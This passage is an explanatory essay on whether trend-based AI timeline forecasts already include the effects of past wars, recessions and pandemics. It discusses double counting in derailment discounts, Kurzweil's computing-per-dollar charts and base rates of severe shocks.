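# Whether AI Trend Forecasts Already Account for Past Interruptions

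## How AI trend forecasts and discounts for interruptions work

An AI trend forecast predicts the future of artificial intelligence from the pace of past growth. The forecaster measures how fast something has grown, such as the computing power used to train AI models, the models' test scores, or the money companies invest in them, and assumes that the growth will continue. Many such forecasts estimate a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did.

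An interruption is an event, such as a war, recession, pandemic or collapse in funding, that slows or halts AI progress for a time. Some forecasters allow for interruptions by lowering the probability, or pushing back the date, that they get from extending a trend. Critics object that past interruptions have already slowed the measured trend. Defenders reply that most trends now in use go back only to about 2010, a period too short and too calm to include the worst interruptions that could happen.

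### Fitting a line and extending it

AI trend forecasts use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to past measurements and extending it forward. The span of years those measurements cover is called the window. Many AI quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten (an order of magnitude). Steady exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and its steepness shows how long the quantity takes to double (its doubling time).

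To get a date, the forecaster chooses a threshold and sees where the line crosses it:

years to threshold = doubling time in years × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Suppose the largest AI model so far took 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, and a forecaster expects a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP to be transformative. Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, would have to grow by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. That would take five years if training compute doubles every six months, and almost 17 years if it doubles every 20 months.

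*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable systems built between 1952 and 2022. The compute used to train such systems doubled every 17 to 29 months until around 2010, and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. The change coincides with the usual starting date for the era of deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, used these trends to project training compute forward from 2022. It took its thresholds from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used biology to estimate how much compute a transformative model might need. The projection passed Cotra's median estimate, about 10³⁴ FLOP, around August 2046, with a 95% range from 2039 to 2060. Epoch AI called its results "projections, not predictions". They show where past trends lead, which may differ from a best guess about what will happen.

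Forecasters also choose the shape of the curve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fits an exponential to its main measure of progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the record much better than a hyperbola or a straight line on an ordinary scale. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because the data show no levelling yet, and without it small differences in the measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

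### Compute, test scores and money

Training compute is the trend with the longest record, and it has lately grown even faster than the 2022 projection. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

Test scores are closer to what people care about, but they are hard to extrapolate because a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, has a maximum score that models can reach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, gives the example of a broad academic test on which the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. That leaves little room for the score to keep rising. METR's time horizon avoids this problem for a while. It is the length of task,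 measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. A time horizon has no maximum and can grow from minutes to hours to weeks, but the supply of long tasks limits what can be measured in practice. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Investment fluctuates the most of these quantities. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), global corporate investment in AI fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, then reached $582 billion in 2025. The total includes mergers and share offerings as well as new funding for companies, so it can rise or fall with the stock market even when the laboratories' work changes little.

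The same event could therefore affect these trends by different amounts. In a financial crash, investment would probably drop within months. Training compute would respond later, since companies would still own their chips and might well finish the data centres they had begun, the largest of which take about two years to build by Epoch AI's estimate. A short crash might barely affect the compute trend. A war that cut off chip exports from Taiwan would reduce the supply of new computing power first. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) cites a figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. Test scores could keep rising for a time as researchers found better ways to use the chips they had, and investment might even rise if governments paid for factories elsewhere. Whether a trend already includes the effects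 of a past recession therefore depends on which trend is being forecast.

### Discounts for interruptions

A derailment discount is a separate adjustment to a forecast for possible interruptions. It either lowers the forecast's probability or moves its date later.

One kind of discount multiplies the trend forecast by the probability that no interruption will delay the outcome past the forecast date. If a trend implies a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an interruption will delay it past that year, the discounted forecast is 60% × 80%, or 48%.

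The other kind of discount adds a delay. Suppose the trend line crosses the threshold at the start of 2036, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of an interruption before then that would delay the crossing by five years. The average delay is 30% of five years, or a year and a half, so the expected date moves to the middle of 2037.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied discounts for interruptions into their forecast. Their contest essay estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split the question into ten steps and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. Three of the steps are interruptions. They gave a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. For depressions, they assumed one every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that one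 would cause a delay past 2043, which makes a 5% loss. Together the three factors multiply the forecast by about 0.6, lowering it from roughly 0.7% to their final answer of 0.4%. This is a large discount in proportion, but the forecast is low mainly because of the other seven steps.

A forecast can also fall below the extended trend line for reasons other than a discount for interruptions. Epoch AI's 2022 projection assumed that the six-month doubling would fade within 8 to 18 years because spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. That limit would apply even if nothing interrupted the trend. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* accepts that current revenue growth, extended with no slowdown, points to full automation of remote work in ten years. It gives that outcome only about a 30% chance, partly because it expects AI systems to become slower and more expensive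 as they take on harder tasks.

### Counting an interruption twice

The disputed question is this: if the past data include interruptions, does a separate discount subtract them twice?

Imagine a quantity that grows tenfold in every normal year and stands still in every interrupted one. Over a window of twenty years, two of them interrupted, it rises by 18 orders of magnitude, or 0.9 a year on average. Extend that rate for ten years and the forecast is a rise of 9 orders of magnitude, where undisturbed growth would have given 10. One lost year is already in there, though nobody put it in on purpose. A forecaster who now takes off another year of normal growth, for the war or recession that the decade may bring, ends up at 8. That assumes two lost years in ten, twice the rate of the past. (A fitted line does not match the simple average exactly, since it also matters when in the window the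 stoppage came.)

Subtracting a year for interruptions double counts them, because their average effect has already lowered the fitted trend. If the same twenty years had passed without interruptions, the line would rise by an order of magnitude a year, and the subtracted year would be the forecast's only allowance for them.

At most, a fitted line carries forward interruptions that are, on average, as frequent and as bad as those in the period it covers. Someone who expects more frequent or worse interruptions can subtract the difference without counting anything twice. For instance, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their odds of war partly because they thought progress towards advanced AI would itself give rival powers a reason to attack, a risk that no past trend could include.

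### What each window contains

Whether a trend forecast already accounts for past interruptions then depends largely on the trend's starting year. The table lists the main possible interruptions since 1950. Its recessions come from *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, a list kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions. An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI.

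| Years | Event | Window from 1950 | Window from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1953 | Korean War, with American and Chinese forces on opposite sides | Yes | No |
| 1953–1954 | US recession, 10 months | Yes | No |
| 1957–1958 | Influenza pandemic | Yes | No |
| 1957–1958 | US recession, 8 months | Yes | No |
| 1960–1961 | US recession, 10 months | Yes | No |
| 1966 | Collapse of US funding for machine translation | Yes | No |
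| 1968–1970 | Influenza pandemic | Yes | No |
| 1969–1970 | US recession, 11 months | Yes | No |
| 1973–1975 | US recession, 16 months | Yes | No |
| 1974–1980 | First AI winter | Yes | No |
| 1980 | US recession, 6 months | Yes | No |
| 1981–1982 | US recession, 16 months | Yes | No |
| 1987–1993 | Second AI winter | Yes | No |
| 1990–1991 | US recession, 8 months | Yes | No |
| 2001 | US recession, 8 months | Yes | No |
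| 2007–2009 | US recession and global financial crisis, 18 months | Yes | No |
| 2020 | US recession, 2 months | Yes | Yes |
| 2020–2023 | COVID-19 pandemic | Yes | Yes |
| 2020–2023 | Global chip shortage | Yes | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Fall in corporate investment in AI | Yes | Yes |
| From 2022 | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Yes | Yes |

By NBER's dates, the US economy was in recession for 113 months between the start of 1950 and November 2026, about one month in eight. Since the start of 2010, it has been in recession for two months out of roughly 200. The financial crisis recession ended in June 2009, half a year before this shorter period begins. NBER has not added a recession since the one in 2020. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* still listed April 2020 as the latest low point in January 2026, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows US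 output growing at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasters can't safely account for past interruptions just by starting the trend in 1950. That period includes decades when training compute doubled about every two years, in step with improvements in computer chips, so a single trend line through all of it would show slower growth for reasons that have little to do with recessions or AI winters.

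Some windows are much shorter than either of these. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, a tenfold rise in the time horizon takes about 21, 14 or 10 months. Only the 2019 window includes the COVID-19 recession, but the pandemic may not explain the slower growth in that window, because the models themselves also changed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

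### Overlapping causes of delay

Forecasters also use "double counting" for a different mistake, in which two causes of delay overlap and the forecaster subtracts the full effect of each. This mistake can occur even in forecasts that don't use a trend line.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war delays transformative AI past some date and a 10% chance that a depression does, but war causes the depression in half of the depression cases. The total chance of delay is then 15%, with 10 points from war, with or without a depression, and 5 from depressions not caused by war. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives an 81% chance of no delay, which overstates the chance of delay at 19%. To correct this, the second factor should use the chance that a depression causes a delay given that no war has already done so.

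Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and forecasts of a global war "may overlap substantially", and settled on one combined figure for severe war. They were less careful about the overlap between pandemics and depressions. They listed a worldwide recession or depression among the ways a pandemic could delay AI, then applied a separate discount for depressions, based on how often depressions happen for any reason. Even if this discount were entirely redundant, removing it would raise their estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

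## The case that the trends already include the interruptions

The main evidence against lowering forecasts to allow for interruptions comes from the history of computers. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, and Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, both argue that the amount of computing a dollar buys rose steadily through two world wars, the Great Depression and every recession since. If they are right, a forecaster who extends that trend has no reason to lower the forecast for the next war or slump.

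### A century of cheaper computing

Ray Kurzweil's chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, on a logarithmic scale, starting with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described "a smooth progression for 110 years" and a trillionfold gain over the last century. He said "you don't see any evidence of impact of the Great Depression", or of either world war or the Cold War. He said there were "lots of computers" on the chart but didn't give a number. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, covers only integrated circuits.

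Kurzweil also thinks the growth has sped up. His appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in mid-century and one year by 2005.

Jurvetson put the claim most strongly in an October 2009 talk at Stanford, *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, where he showed Kurzweil's chart and said there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". On steve.blog, he extended the chart to 2016 and called the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that booms and slumps do not set it. He acknowledged that the sales, profits and fates of computer companies swing wildly. He repeated the claim in *Moore Evermore in Computer History* (2015), adding that before Moore's first paper in 1965, nobody who built these machines knew there was a curve to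 keep up with.

The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar chart from 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) measured millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per $1,000 and found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, then a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. He wrote that the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the Second World War. Kurzweil's chart also includes a wartime machine, which the British used to break German ciphers. So a trend fitted across the 1940s includes the war's effects on computing, both the advances it sped up and any it delayed.

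### The argument in steps

Kurzweil and Jurvetson leave the inference from their charts to future forecasts mostly unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The record contains interruptions. (An observation, though its truth depends on the window.)
2. The fitted rate is the rate that people achieved in spite of those interruptions. (Also an observation, provided the measurements are sound and the line fits the whole period.)
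3. The future will bring about as many interruptions, of about the same severity, and they will affect progress about as much. (An assumption.)
4. So the fitted rate needs no further reduction. (The conclusion.)

This is a good argument if the third step holds. Kurzweil and Jurvetson go further than it requires and believe that the interruptions left no mark on the trend at all. If they are right, a separate discount would be wrong because wars and depressions do not slow computing, rather than because it would count past losses twice.

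Which of these claims a forecaster relies on makes a large practical difference. If the trend averages in past losses, someone who worries about a great war can fairly object that a line fitted from 2010 leaves out losses of that kind. But if interruptions have no effect, a line fitted to calm years is as good as one fitted to terrible years, and it doesn't matter that the recent record is short. The no-effect claim would settle the whole dispute, at least for computing per dollar, but it is much harder to establish.

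Moore's law alone can't show that the trends already include major interruptions, because its decades were fairly peaceful ones for the chip industry. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, marvelled in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that chips had improved "without interruption for 50 years". Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that the law's first 60 years saw no major wars in the countries that mattered to it, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United States. The claim that the trends include the world wars and the Great Depression therefore rests entirely on machines built before 1950.

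### Who applies it to AI

Few forecasters explicitly apply this argument to AI timelines. Kurzweil comes closest. In the same 2009 interview, he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, a date he said he had been "very consistent" about, and he made no allowance for wars or depressions. He did not give the smoothness of the hardware curve as his reason for leaving them out.

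In an online discussion, one critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw no sign of past financial crises in the growth of model sizes, training compute or the ratings of chess programs. The critic guessed that about one crisis in ten would seriously delay transformative AI, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed that one severe depression in two would. Using the critic's figure and keeping their odds of a depression would shrink the discount from 5% to 1%. This is a milder form of the no-effect claim, since it concerns how much harm a depression does and would apply even to a forecast that didn't use a trend line. The critic also conceded that a fall in capital spending might start to matter once the leading models became extremely expensive, as they now have after the recent surge in corporate investment.

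Another critic complained that the essay counted extreme events that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an investment boom. A fitted trend includes the lucky accelerations of its period as well as the setbacks, as Moravec's wartime machines suggest. A forecaster who subtracts for future setbacks because they are extraordinary should therefore consider adding something for extraordinary good luck.

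### Why computing might keep its pace

Defenders of the no-effect claim need to explain how an industry could pass through a depression unharmed. They offer several explanations, which vary a good deal in quality.

Competition is one reason a trend can continue after a firm or country drops out, since its rivals still want to get ahead, perhaps even more than before. Kelly writes that IBM, which dominated hard disks, improved their density by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991. Makers of smaller disks then began to improve faster, so IBM raised its target to 60%, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Kelly suspects that chips would have kept improving even if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, though perhaps more slowly.

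If competition and money can speed a trend up, as in these examples, their absence can presumably slow it down. Kelly accepts that both money and laws change the slope. He reports that the cost of long-distance communication halved every 79 months before American deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. Besides rivalry, Moore's law depended on coordination. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (2023) describes work by the historian Cyrus Mody, who treats the law as a target that chip makers, their suppliers and their customers all worked towards, so that each could invest on a known timetable. For much of its history the industry could also count on steady public funding. Such an arrangement can survive the failure of one company quite easily, but it would do worse if a war or a debt crisis cut off everyone's money at once.

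Jurvetson told his Stanford audience that university labs were "booming like crazy" in the middle of a recession, and that companies bringing out new products afterwards might find pent-up demand. The point about demand fits awkwardly with his claim that innovation has no link to the economy. If customers' spending drives progress, a long enough slump should slow it, and pent-up demand can at most help progress recover later.

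Kurzweil puts more weight on substitution between technologies. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors took over. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and a series of these curves can look like one long exponential. This is a decent explanation of how computing kept improving past the physical limits of its parts. But researchers can anticipate a physical limit and work on a replacement while the old technology is still selling, whereas a war, blockade or banking collapse may disrupt both technologies at once.

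The last explanation is that progress catches up afterwards. Kurzweil writes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that recessions are "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, and that the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without them. He says this of the economy as a whole. His equations for computing imply something less comforting. They make the growth of technical knowledge, *W*, depend on the existing stock of knowledge and on the resources people devote to computing, *N*:

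d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *N* × *W*

where *c* is a constant. Kurzweil assumes that *N* grows exponentially without a break. Suppose instead that a depression cuts *N* for three years, after which it snaps back fully to its old path. Nothing in the equation makes up for the research that people did not do in those years, so *W* stays below its old path by a constant factor for good. The delay measured in years does shrink, because growth keeps getting faster. To erase it altogether, *N* would have to overshoot its old path for a while. (How to treat catching up in a fitted trend is a statistical question of its own.)

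At least one computing trend also failed to recover soon after an interruption. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber examined several such trends for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They report that the cost of a gigabyte of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a time and then stayed fairly flat up to the time of writing, even though competition and pent-up demand were both present and a regional flood is a much smaller disruption than a world war.

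### What the charts can and cannot reveal

All of this assumes that the charts are accurate enough to reveal an interruption. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher who studied the chip industry, doubted it. He complained in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that people had stretched the law well past Moore's assumptions. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising Tuomi's case, says the data tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular eighteen months. Over 30 years, the slower rate gives a thousandfold gain instead of a millionfold one. Kling adds that Tuomi saw improvements in computing as a response to demand, the opposite of Jurvetson's view.

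In *An Abstract from Moore's Law*, a mailing-list copy of his own summary, Tuomi charges that "some of the kinks in historical evolution have been eliminated" in the course of extending Moore's law. Someone looking for the effects of a war or a recession would need to see those kinks.

Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. The one he used at MIT in 1967 ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, while one he had recently bought ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. If Tuomi was correct, he said, these machines "never really existed". Muehlhauser and Rieber think the two men were talking past each other, because Tuomi had never said that progress was linear, and he was using "exponential" in the strict sense while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Kurzweil's reply is convincing as a defence of rapid growth, since the newer machine was 4,000 times as fast for perhaps a thousandth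 of the price. But two data points give only the average growth rate between them, and the same average could come from steady growth or from growth that stopped for five years and then sped up. The comparison therefore can't show whether growth was exponential in the strict sense, which is the sense that matters for the question of interruptions.

The data are hard to check. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find Kurzweil's sources for a later version of the chart, which runs to 2010, or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. An unsigned reply in the comments on steve.blog states that the chart uses constant dollars. Inflation makes little difference to a trillionfold rise, but it matters for single episodes. US prices fell by roughly a quarter in the early 1930s. If computing per dollar doubled every three years, an unadjusted chart would show that fall as well over a year of apparent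 progress during the Depression. Muehlhauser and Rieber built their own inflation-adjusted series from other data and found that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially. This supports Kurzweil on the long trend, but they did not test whether wars or recessions had slowed it.

The choice of machines is another weakness. Jurvetson explained that the dots are the price-performance leaders of their day, so the chart has no dot for a year in which nobody beat the record. If a leading machine in 1930 was followed by one in 1936 that gave four times as much computing per dollar, the line between them would show steady doubling every three years, even if progress had stopped until 1935 and the whole gain had come in the final year. Moravec's chart has more machines and a visible spread of better and worse ones, which helps, but he too was drawing a century-long trend rather than looking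 for gaps.

The chart's logarithmic scale also makes interruptions hard to see. A trillionfold rise covers twelve orders of magnitude. If computing had stood still for three years in the 1930s, when it normally doubled every three years, the loss would have been a factor of two, or about a fortieth of the chart's height. The claim that "you don't see any evidence" is a judgement made by eye, and few people would spot a gap that small among scattered dots.

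A more recent example shows how forgiving such charts are. A comment under the steve.blog post notes that a $1,200 graphics card of 2016 could do 11 trillion operations a second, and places it "perfectly on the line". Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives a formula for the line, with *S* as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2016 the formula yields about 6.5 × 10¹³. The card delivers about 9 × 10¹² per $1,000, roughly a seventh of that, which puts it nearly three years behind the formula. The comparison is rough, because Kurzweil's "calculations" are not quite the same as the card's operations and correcting for inflation would narrow the gap somewhat. Still, many derailment discounts are meant to cover a delay of two or three years, and on this chart a delay of that size looks like a perfect fit.

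People also tend to choose trends that have lasted. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and the capacity of memory chips doubled only once between 2006 and 2010, after two decades in which it had quadrupled every three years. Physics and manufacturing trouble caused those slowdowns, but they affected what people chose to measure next just as a shock would. Kelly observes that when one measure flattens out, the industry starts to care about another, so that Moore's law, suitably redefined, "will never end". He means this as praise, but switching measures discards the evidence needed to test whether shocks leave a mark.

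### From cheaper computing to AI progress

Even a perfect record for computing per dollar would settle only part of the question about AI. Kurzweil called the hardware forecast "pretty non-controversial" and said the more interesting issue was "will we have the software?" He based his answer on progress in scanning and simulating the brain. Those are separate trends with much shorter histories, and neither includes the Depression.

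Training compute, the trend that most AI forecasters now use, also depends heavily on developers' spending, which Kurzweil's chart leaves out. The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends and how much computing each dollar buys. If computing per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil claimed in 2005, it would account for a factor of two in the recent fivefold yearly growth. The remaining factor of two and a half would have to come mostly from bigger budgets. If computing per dollar doubled only every three years, a figure Kling takes from Tuomi, budgets would have to supply nearly all of the growth.

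A recession or a funding collapse would do its damage by cutting budgets. Jurvetson's version of the no-effect claim doesn't cover budgets, because he exempted revenues and profits, which companies and their investors use to pay for training runs.

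## The case that the recent record is too short and too calm

Forecasters fit AI trends to data starting in 2010 or 2019. The years since then include no war between great powers, no depression and no pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, so the fitted trends can't reflect how much such events would slow progress. On this view, a forecaster who lowers a forecast to allow for a great-power war is counting that slowdown for the first time.

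The argument applies only to severe interruptions. Both windows already include COVID-19 and a two-month recession, so anyone who lowers a forecast to allow for similar events may well be counting them twice.

### How easily a short record misses a disaster

Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes once a century on average, which means a chance of about 1% each year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders work out the chance that it strikes at least once in 20 years:

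1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If there are five such disasters, each equally rare and independent of the others, the chance of at least one is much higher:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So a forecaster could reasonably neglect any one of the five, but would probably be wrong to neglect them all.

By the same arithmetic, any given once-a-century disaster had an 84% chance of not occurring from 2010 to 2026, and a 92% chance of not occurring since 2019. We would therefore expect a calm record even if the danger is real. Economists call it a peso problem when someone estimates an average from a sample in which a rare, large event could have happened but did not.

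If the five disasters are independent, there was a 43% chance that none of them would occur since 2010. That chance is higher if they tend to occur together, as when a war causes a depression, which makes the calm even weaker evidence of safety.

### How often severe shocks happen

"Once a century" is a convenient assumption. To check it, a forecaster needs to calculate the base rate, or how often such events have happened per year, from records much longer than those of AI.

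Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) tests whether the relative peace since 1945 could be due to chance. Even in a model where the underlying risk of war never changes, long quiet periods occur by luck, and Clauset found that the postwar peace could be one of them. He concluded that this peace may be "substantially more fragile than proponents believe".

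His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports that a new war began every 1.91 years on average and that 79% ended within two years. At that rate, about nine new wars would begin between 2010 and 2026. But battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War, and a sample of nine wars will usually not include the deadliest kind. Recent AI trends therefore probably include the effects of ordinary wars but not those of the very large wars that worry people most.

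In an interview for the Nautilus article *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before its length alone could rule out chance as the explanation. If the decades since 1945 are too few to show that great wars have become rarer, 17 calm years are almost no evidence that they have.

Clauset's test found no change, but nuclear weapons or trade may still have lowered the risk by an amount too small for it to detect. He said that a richer model, with information on who fought and why, might need fewer years of peace to show whether the risk had changed.

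Battle deaths are also a poor guide to the harm a war would do to AI. The Iran–Iraq War killed hundreds of thousands of people and had little effect on the chip industry. A blockade of Taiwan might kill far fewer people but still stop most of the world's production of advanced chips.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled four centuries of epidemic records in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They estimate that a pandemic as intense as the one in 1918 now recurs about every 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. This implies about a 5% chance in any 20-year period, well below the 18% for a once-a-century event.

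Marani and colleagues, unlike Clauset, found that the risk has changed a great deal over time. Since 1600, the yearly chance of a pandemic like 1918's has been as high as 1.9%, and it is now close to its lowest in the record. They expect new diseases to pass from animals to people more often as the environment changes, which could make extreme epidemics up to three times as likely in the coming decades. Tripling today's rate gives about a 14% chance of such a pandemic over 20 years. They also think earlier researchers missed how likely extreme epidemics are partly because their records were too short. Sceptics make much the same complaint about AI trends.

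There are conflicting estimates of the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported the figure from Marani and colleagues' study as about 2% a year, which would make the chance 33% in 20 years. But Marani and colleagues put the chance of experiencing such a pandemic in a lifetime at about 38%, which over a 75-year life is only 0.6% a year, or 12% in 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the 2% rate but mistakenly give the chance of avoiding a COVID-like pandemic for 20 years, 66.8%, as the chance of having one.

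The disagreement matters little for trends fitted from 2010, since those already include COVID-19. One such pandemic in 17 years is a rate of nearly 6% a year, about three times the higher estimate. If COVID-19 slowed AI at all, these trends overstate how much pandemics like it slow AI over the long run. They include no slowdown from a worse pandemic.

### A forecast from 2023 that priced the missing events

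Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the fullest attempt to put numbers on the missing events. Their essay came out in June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and is best read as a forecast from that time. Besides war, pandemics and depressions, it counts regulation and delays caused by AI itself as possible derailments. The table shows how much each of these five sociopolitical factors lowers the final estimate.

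| Factor removed | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 | Forecast without the factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40% |
| Regulation | 70% | 0.57% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 0.44% |
| War | 70% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 0.44% |
| Severe depressions | 95% | 0.42% |
| War, pandemics and depressions | 60% | 0.67% |
| All five | 38% | 1.06% |

Removing all five derailment factors raises the forecast only from 0.4% to about 1.1%, because the five technical steps alone make it very low. The derailment factors would matter far more in an optimistic forecast. The three interruptions alone would cut a 60% chance by 2043 to 36%.

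However, an optimist shouldn't borrow these factors unchanged. The 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AI past 2043, not the chance that no war happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, so their 30% chance of derailment implies that about three in four such wars would delay transformative AI past 2043.

That share depends on how close to the deadline AI would otherwise have arrived. If a war sets progress back by five years, transformative AI that was on course for 2041 arrives in 2046 and misses the deadline. If it was on course for 2032, it arrives in 2037, six years before the deadline. Sanders made this point himself in the debate that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He and his co-author thought AI would arrive late in the period if it arrived at all, so almost any serious delay would push it past the deadline. For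 someone who expects AI in the early 2030s, it would still arrive in time after most delays.

For the same reason, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply much smaller discounts to their forecast for 2100. The longer period leaves time for many more disasters, but a ten-year setback in the 2030s would rarely change whether something happens by 2100.

Long-run base rates also suggest a smaller discount for 2043 than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. Two world wars in roughly two centuries is about one a century, or an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years. If three in four would cause a delay past the deadline, the chance of avoiding such a delay from war is about 86%, instead of their 70%. For pandemics, if the chance of another 1918 is 5% and half would cause such a delay, the share they use for depressions, the chance of avoiding one is about 98%. Multiplying these two figures by their 95% for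 depressions gives about 80%, so the discount is 20% rather than 40%.

Most of the difference comes from war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were thinking of a war over Taiwan and of rival powers fighting over AI itself. Neither danger has a useful historical rate, so their extra 16 points for war depend on judgement. Those points may be right, but readers can't check them against the record as they can the rest.

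### Whether the essay counts anything twice

One critic on the forum observed that the 70% for war is the ratio of a forecast that accounts for war to the forecast made before anyone considered it, rather than a separate event. The same is true of every derailment discount applied by multiplication, and the ratio is correct only if the earlier forecast left war out. Sanders confirmed that the technical steps were meant to describe a world in which nothing derails progress.

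Allyn-Feuer and Sanders "rely heavily on projections of current rates", and interruptions may have affected those rates. One of their hardware trends runs from 2006 to 2021, which includes the global financial crisis and nearly two years of COVID-19. Another runs from about 2020 to 2023, almost entirely within the pandemic.

The discount for war easily passes the test because it is mainly for a war that stops the production of advanced chips, and neither window contains one. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine falls within the later window, but it did not stop that production.

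The discount for depressions also avoids double counting, though less obviously. The financial crisis may well have slowed the hardware trend that starts in 2006. But the essay subtracts only for depressions of a severity seen once every 200 years, and the 2007–2009 recession was milder.

Pandemics are the difficult case, because the essay uses the global chip shortage of 2020–2023 twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite it as evidence that manufacturers are slow to expand chip production, which is one reason they lower their estimate for that step to 46%. They cite it again as evidence that pandemics disrupt the supply of technology, to support their 10% discount for pandemics.

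One event can be evidence for two different claims, so a forecaster who draws two lessons from the chip shortage isn't subtracting the same thing twice. The shortage showed that manufacturers can't build new factories quickly even when customers are desperate for chips, which would be true without a pandemic. It also showed that a pandemic can disrupt supply and demand at the same time.

If closed factories and delayed shipments slowed the growth of chip production in those years, the first estimate, 46%, is too low for a world without derailments. It would already include part of a pandemic's effect, which the separate pandemic discount then subtracts again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have avoided this by measuring how fast the industry expanded in ordinary years, or by limiting the pandemic discount to events worse than COVID-19.

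On balance, these are both legitimate uses, and they overlap only slightly. Removing the pandemic discount entirely would raise the final forecast only from 0.40% to 0.44%. The objection also doesn't apply to a discount for a pandemic on the scale of 1918, since neither window contains one.

### Objections from the forum and the replies

Several critics found other faults in the derailment factors. One suspected that the disasters cause one another, citing the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, each of which helped cause the next. This critic suggested putting all the causes of delay into one group.

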